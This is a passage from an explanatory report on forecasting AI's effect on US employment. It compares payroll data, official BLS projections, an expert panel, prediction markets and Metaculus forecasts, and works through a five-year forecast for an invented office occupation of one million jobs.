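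The size of the effect depends on which workers the forecast covers. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds held fewer than 10% of jobs in 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 in those occupations therefore equals less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), even if AI caused all of it. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because their employment in less exposed occupations grew.

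For the country as a whole, the survey's gap of 2 to 5 points for 2022–24 is a better starting point than 19%. The payroll gap between the most and least exposed fifths has since grown from 13 points to about 20. If the national gap grew in proportion, it would now be roughly 3 to 7 points, but checking this will require newer survey data.

These figures allow a rough first test of Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs, which implies a loss of 13% a year. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths, a proxy for entry-level white-collar workers, has fallen by about 3% a year since ChatGPT came out. Relative to their less exposed peers, it has fallen by about 6% a year, and by about 5% over the year to June 2026. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss is less than half the pace the warning implies, and these records don't yet show a sharp acceleration.

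## How to choose a method and set the numbers for AI

Payroll records show what has happened to young workers since ChatGPT came out, but colleges planning courses and governments budgeting for retraining need forecasts for 2030 or later. The method to use depends on whether they want to forecast which occupations will shrink, how many jobs those occupations will lose, how soon, or what will happen to total employment.

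### Matching the question to the method

| Question | Has a scored record | Has none | Benchmark to start from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which occupations? | Official projections; measures of routine work; older exposure indices (weak) | Newer exposure indices, beyond the first few years | The occupation's own trend |
| How many jobs? | Official projections | Exposure indices, which give no number; polls | Base rate for occupations of similar size |
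| How soon? | Executives' forecasts of their own AI use, six months ahead | Exposure indices; polls | Speed at which earlier machines spread |
| Total employment? | Official projections; prediction markets, for the near future | Sums of exposed jobs; expert panels on AI | Growth of the labour force |

For large occupations that have been declining for years, few methods predict further decline better than past trends. For other occupations, the official projections are a reasonable start, though their accuracy varies with the kind of work. In the evaluation for 2014–24, the BLS projections were more accurate than an assumption of equal growth for office staff and computing jobs, but slightly less accurate for management, legal, education, and arts and media jobs. The differences were small and cover only one decade, but they give a forecaster little reason to prefer the official figure for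 lawyers or managers.

Exposure indices can help rank occupations, but the occupations that the BLS projects will shrink fastest by 2035 began declining long before chatbots. They include word processors and typists (down 34%) and data entry keyers (down 26%), according to TechInformed. An index that changes with the technology is preferable to a fixed one. Lund and colleagues describe several newer kinds of index, including scores tied to benchmark results and data on actual use.

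The number of jobs an occupation will lose is harder to forecast than its rank among occupations. Official projections of job growth were off by about 15 percentage points on average for Handel's 26 occupations, and the New York Fed's repeated surveys count firms rather than jobs. The base rate matters most for this number because it also shows how wide the forecast range should be.

No method has forecast timing well. Robotics experts expected robots to spread faster than they did, while service firms in New York underestimated how fast they would adopt AI. A forecaster can start with the growth rate of an earlier technology, such as the 25% a year by which the number of computers grew in the 1960s and 1970s, and adjust the estimate each year using surveys of AI use.

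The official projections of total employment have a long record, but they can never show mass unemployment because their method assumes full employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) puts job growth at 3.5% for 2025–35, down from 10.9% in the previous decade. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would rise but the projected number of jobs would stay the same. The agency adds that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The projection is therefore best used as a forecast of how many people will want work, with a separate estimate of how many will find it.

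### Expert panels

Experts can consider possibilities that the official method excludes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

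Participants judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists gave these probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They then forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

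| Economists' median forecast | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | about 59% | 55.0% |

The study's best-known figure, 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050, comes from the difference between 59.2% and 55.0%. Those 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million adults, give 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down. The figure applies only if progress is rapid, which the economists gave a one-in-seven chance. Their all-things-considered forecast for 2050 is 0.9 points below the slow case, or about 2.4 million people. For 2030 the difference is 0.5 points, or about 1.4 million. These comparisons are rough, because the slow case also includes some effects of AI.

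The experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore not settle the argument about jobs.

Each participant also ranked ten of 43 occupational groups by expected growth to 2030. The economists' rankings were unrelated to Eloundou's exposure scores. They expected clerks, machine operators and assemblers to decline and care workers and health professionals to grow. Their ranking resembles the older one by routine work, which did at least as well as any index in the 2010s. By 2030 we should know which ranking was better.

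The panel's forecasts have no track record yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, the organisers expect to learn over time whose forecasts were most accurate. One early test is the labour force participation rate in 2030, which superforecasters expected to be 62%, the same as in February 2026, and economists expected to be 61%. The expert sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists were in the group the researchers classed as well known.

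### Prediction markets and platforms

Prediction markets have the best record on economic questions, but only over short periods. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, tested the forecasts implied by prices on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. According to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026), these forecasts were about as accurate as Bloomberg's consensus of forecasters on unemployment and core inflation, and more accurate on headline inflation. The day before each meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the market had always favoured the decision the committee went on to make. But traders have far more evidence about a decision due the next day than anyone has about employment in 2031.

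Metaculus, where volunteers compete for accuracy without staking money, has questions directly about occupations. The table shows the forecasts from its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* as of 5 December 2026, each comparing a future year with 2025.

| Change in US jobs | 2030, median | 2030, middle half of forecast | 2035, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% | −2.2% |
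| All jobs, if AI stops improving | +0.9% | −3.4% to +4.9% | +0.7% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% | −10.4% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −14.3% to +4.1% | −9.7% |
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −11.4% to +5.6% | −6.5% |
| Schoolteachers | −0.9% | −8.7% to +5.4% | −3.3% |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +0.3% to +17.9% | +11.8% |

The two rows for all jobs imply that further progress in AI will reduce employment by about 1.8% by 2030 and 2.9% by 2035. These figures are approximate because different people answered the two questions. Metaculus uses the official projection as a baseline with little or no AI and attributes the shortfall from it mainly to AI. But the official figure for 2035 is 5.7 points above the platform's, and the platform's forecasts imply that further AI progress explains only about half of that gap. Forecasters must have expected the rest to come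 from something else, such as a recession or the continued spread of existing AI.

Some forecasts depart from exposure scores. Forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, despite their high scores, because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace some warehouse workers by 2035, although those workers score low. Forecasts differ most from official figures on computing. The BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3% by 2035, while Metaculus forecasts that jobs for software developers, who are part of that group, will fall by about a tenth.

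Metaculus has a published record of good calibration, but its questions about jobs cover longer periods than most of the questions in that record. Its longer forecasts have also changed a lot. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put the average fall in employment by 2035 at 17.2% in the hardest-hit occupations. By December 2026, the average fall forecast for the three hardest-hit occupations was 9.6%. Only 61 people had forecast software jobs for 2035, so a few of them changing their minds could shift that forecast.

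### A worked forecast for one million jobs

In this example, an invented office occupation has one million jobs in December 2026 and a high exposure score. The task is to forecast its employment in December 2031. The occupation has no clear trend of its own, so the forecast starts from the base rate.

**Base rate.** Handel's figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics cover occupations with more than 250,000 jobs between 1999 and 2018. Half of the jobs were in occupations that grew by less than about 4.9% a decade, while total jobs grew by 8.6% a decade. The official projection for total job growth is now 3.5%. Adjusting for this slower growth gives 1.049 × 1.035 / 1.086, or 1.00, so the typical large occupation should stay about the same size. The forecast therefore starts at 1,000,000 jobs.

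**Growth gap.** In the OECD's test, employment grew by 6% over seven years in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the other half. At that pace, the gap over five years is about 7.4%. The base rate describes the middle of all occupations, so an occupation in the riskier half should be about half the gap below it, or 3.8%. That leaves 962,000 jobs.

Recent American data suggest a similar shift. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026), employment in 18 AI-exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. If that gap of one percentage point a year continued, it would reach about 5% over five years. The 18 include medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so combined employment in the others fell by more than 0.2%.

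**Firms' plans.** American executives expected AI to cut employment by 1.2% in three years. If the whole cut falls on the most exposed two fifths of jobs, those jobs shrink by 3% in three years and, at the same rate, 5% in five. These are plans, so they need a discount. Across both rounds of the New York Fed's surveys, reported by Liberty Street Economics, the share of service firms that laid people off because of AI was about 30% of the share that had expected to. The equivalent figure for holding back on hiring is about 87%, from the one available comparison. British executives expected two thirds of their cuts to come through reduced hiring, so the combined ratio is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.87 × 2/3, or about 0.7. This lowers the five-year loss from 5% to 3.5%.

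The central forecast is therefore 1,000,000 × 1.00 × 0.962 × 0.965, or about 930,000 jobs. Multiplying the last two figures assumes they are separate effects. If executives' answers partly reflected the decline already under way in such occupations, the forecast counts some losses twice and should be closer to 960,000.

In Handel's figures, the middle 80% of jobs in large occupations were in occupations whose employment changed by between −17% and +27% a decade, or −21% and +21% after scaling for slower national growth. If each occupation kept a steady pace, the five-year range would be −11% to +10%. If good and bad years came at random, the five-year range would be almost as wide as the ten-year one, because Handel's rates are 19-year averages, which smooth out the swings. A range halfway between the two, centred on 930,000 jobs, runs from about 780,000 to 1,070,000 and implies roughly a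 9% chance that the occupation loses a quarter of its jobs.

| Inputs | Jobs in 2031 |
|---|---|
| All three, with firms' plans discounted | 930,000 |
| No base rate (assume jobs grow as fast as all US jobs did in 2015–25) | 980,000 |
| No growth gap | 965,000 |
| No firms' plans | 960,000 |
| Firms' plans without the discount | 915,000 |

Dropping any one input changes the forecast by 50,000 jobs or fewer, while the range meant to cover 80% of outcomes is almost 300,000 jobs wide. The discount, which rests on two survey rounds in one region, changes the forecast by only 15,000. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on the range. Metaculus forecasters are even less certain, since the middle half of their forecast for software developers in 2030 is nearly as wide as this 80% range.

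The official count each spring would be the most useful new evidence. The central forecast implies a loss of about 1.5% a year. According to the Daily Herald, the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8%, or 130,180, in the year to May 2025, almost as much as the BLS projects for the whole of 2025–35. Five such years would take the invented occupation to the bottom of its range. One such year should move the forecast only part of the way towards that rate, since the employer survey is not designed to measure trends. Two in a row would justify moving the centre of the forecast to around 800,000.

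If the New York Fed found that as many firms had laid people off as had expected to, the discount should be removed. Conversely, two years of growth at or above the national average would suggest that demand for the occupation's work was rising faster than automation was reducing the need for workers, and the forecast should return to about a million.

### Does the past record apply to AI?

All three inputs describe the past or adjust for it, so the forecast depends on the assumption that AI will resemble earlier technologies. The best argument for that assumption is the speed of adoption. The economists on the expert panel pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. In the New York Fed's 2026 survey, three quarters of service firms described their AI investments as minimal to modest, and about 5% called AI a major strategic investment.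 Metaculus reports that 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. Its forecasters expect 52% in 2030, which would require growth of 30% to 40% a year. Hunt and Hunt assumed the same growth rate for robots, but the actual rate was about 23%.

Even an obsolete occupation takes time to disappear. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster for Metaculus, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had largely removed the need for them. That is a loss of 13% a year, the same pace Amodei's warning implies for entry-level white-collar jobs. The warning therefore amounts to a claim that a large part of office work will become obsolete, as film processing did.

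Demand is another reason to expect continuity. Software that gives automated investment advice has existed since the early 2000s, but the number of personal financial advisors grew by 30% between 2008 and 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that cheaper advice may have brought in customers who could not afford it before. AI also creates some work directly. The bureau expects firms that provide computing infrastructure and data processing to add 120,400 jobs by 2035, about a sixth of the 752,100 it expects office and administrative occupations to lose.

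Earlier false alarms are a reason to doubt forecasts of job losses, but a weaker one than people often claim. Forecasters overestimated robots in the 1980s, and newspapers misread the 47% estimate after 2013. These errors show that alarming forecasts tend to be too early, but the losses can still come, as they eventually did for bank tellers.

The historical record is a small sample, because Handel's 669 occupations all passed through the same few waves of technology. Suppose we count four waves (mainframes, robots, microcomputers and the internet), none of which emptied large occupations within a few years. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%, that the next wave will also be gradual, and 17% that it will not. The chance of an exception would be 25% with two waves and 8% with ten. The rule ignores everything else known about AI, but it shows that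 a short record of gradual change cannot justify near-certainty that the next wave will be gradual too.

AI also affects work that forecasters once thought safe. The OECD's gap between riskier and safer occupations rests on judgements made in 2013 by Frey and Osborne's Oxford group. The gap is probably still informative for clerks, but it is of little use for writers and software engineers, whom Frey and Osborne put at low risk.

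The strongest objection is that AI is improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks. On software alone, this already looks better than the expert panel's slow scenario for 2030, in which AI does half of one-day freelance jobs. The comparison is incomplete because the panel's scenarios also covered robots and required AI to match people on cost and reliability. Still, panellists who thought slow progress quite likely in early 2026 would have reason to think it less likely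 now.

AI's progress on software may not be typical of its progress on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability around the time companies released reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that tasks whose results are hard to check may not have sped up as much. Tests can show whether a program works, but a manager may not learn for months whether a negotiation or a hiring decision went well. AI's progress on jobs made up of such tasks could lag well behind the METR trend.

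Even people who expect a long wait have shortened their estimates. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Patel, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what people can) was about three decades away. In the November 2026 debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also estimated about a 20% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029.

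In the worked forecast, someone who expects continuity would keep the base rate, replace the OECD's gap with the smaller American one that Coelli and Borland found, and discount all of firms' plans by the 30% ratio for layoffs. This would raise the forecast to about 970,000. Someone who expects a break would use the recent gap of one point a year and drop the discount, because executives have underestimated their use of AI. This would lower the forecast to about 905,000. Both changes are small compared with the width of the range.

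Someone sceptical of the past record should mainly object to the base rate's lower tail. If AI surpasses every expert by the end of 2028, to which Erdil gives a 20% chance, and the occupation then shrinks as fast as photographic process workers did, it would have about 640,000 jobs in 2031. Giving that outcome a 20% weight and the original forecast 80% lowers the median only from 930,000 to about 910,000, but it lowers the bottom of the 80% range from 780,000 to about 640,000.

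The past record is a fair guide to the most likely outcome over five years, because firms would need time to reorganise even if AI improved very quickly. But it is a poor guide to the worst plausible outcome. A college deciding how many students to admit can reasonably plan around the median, while a government deciding how large a retraining fund it might need should plan for the lower figure.
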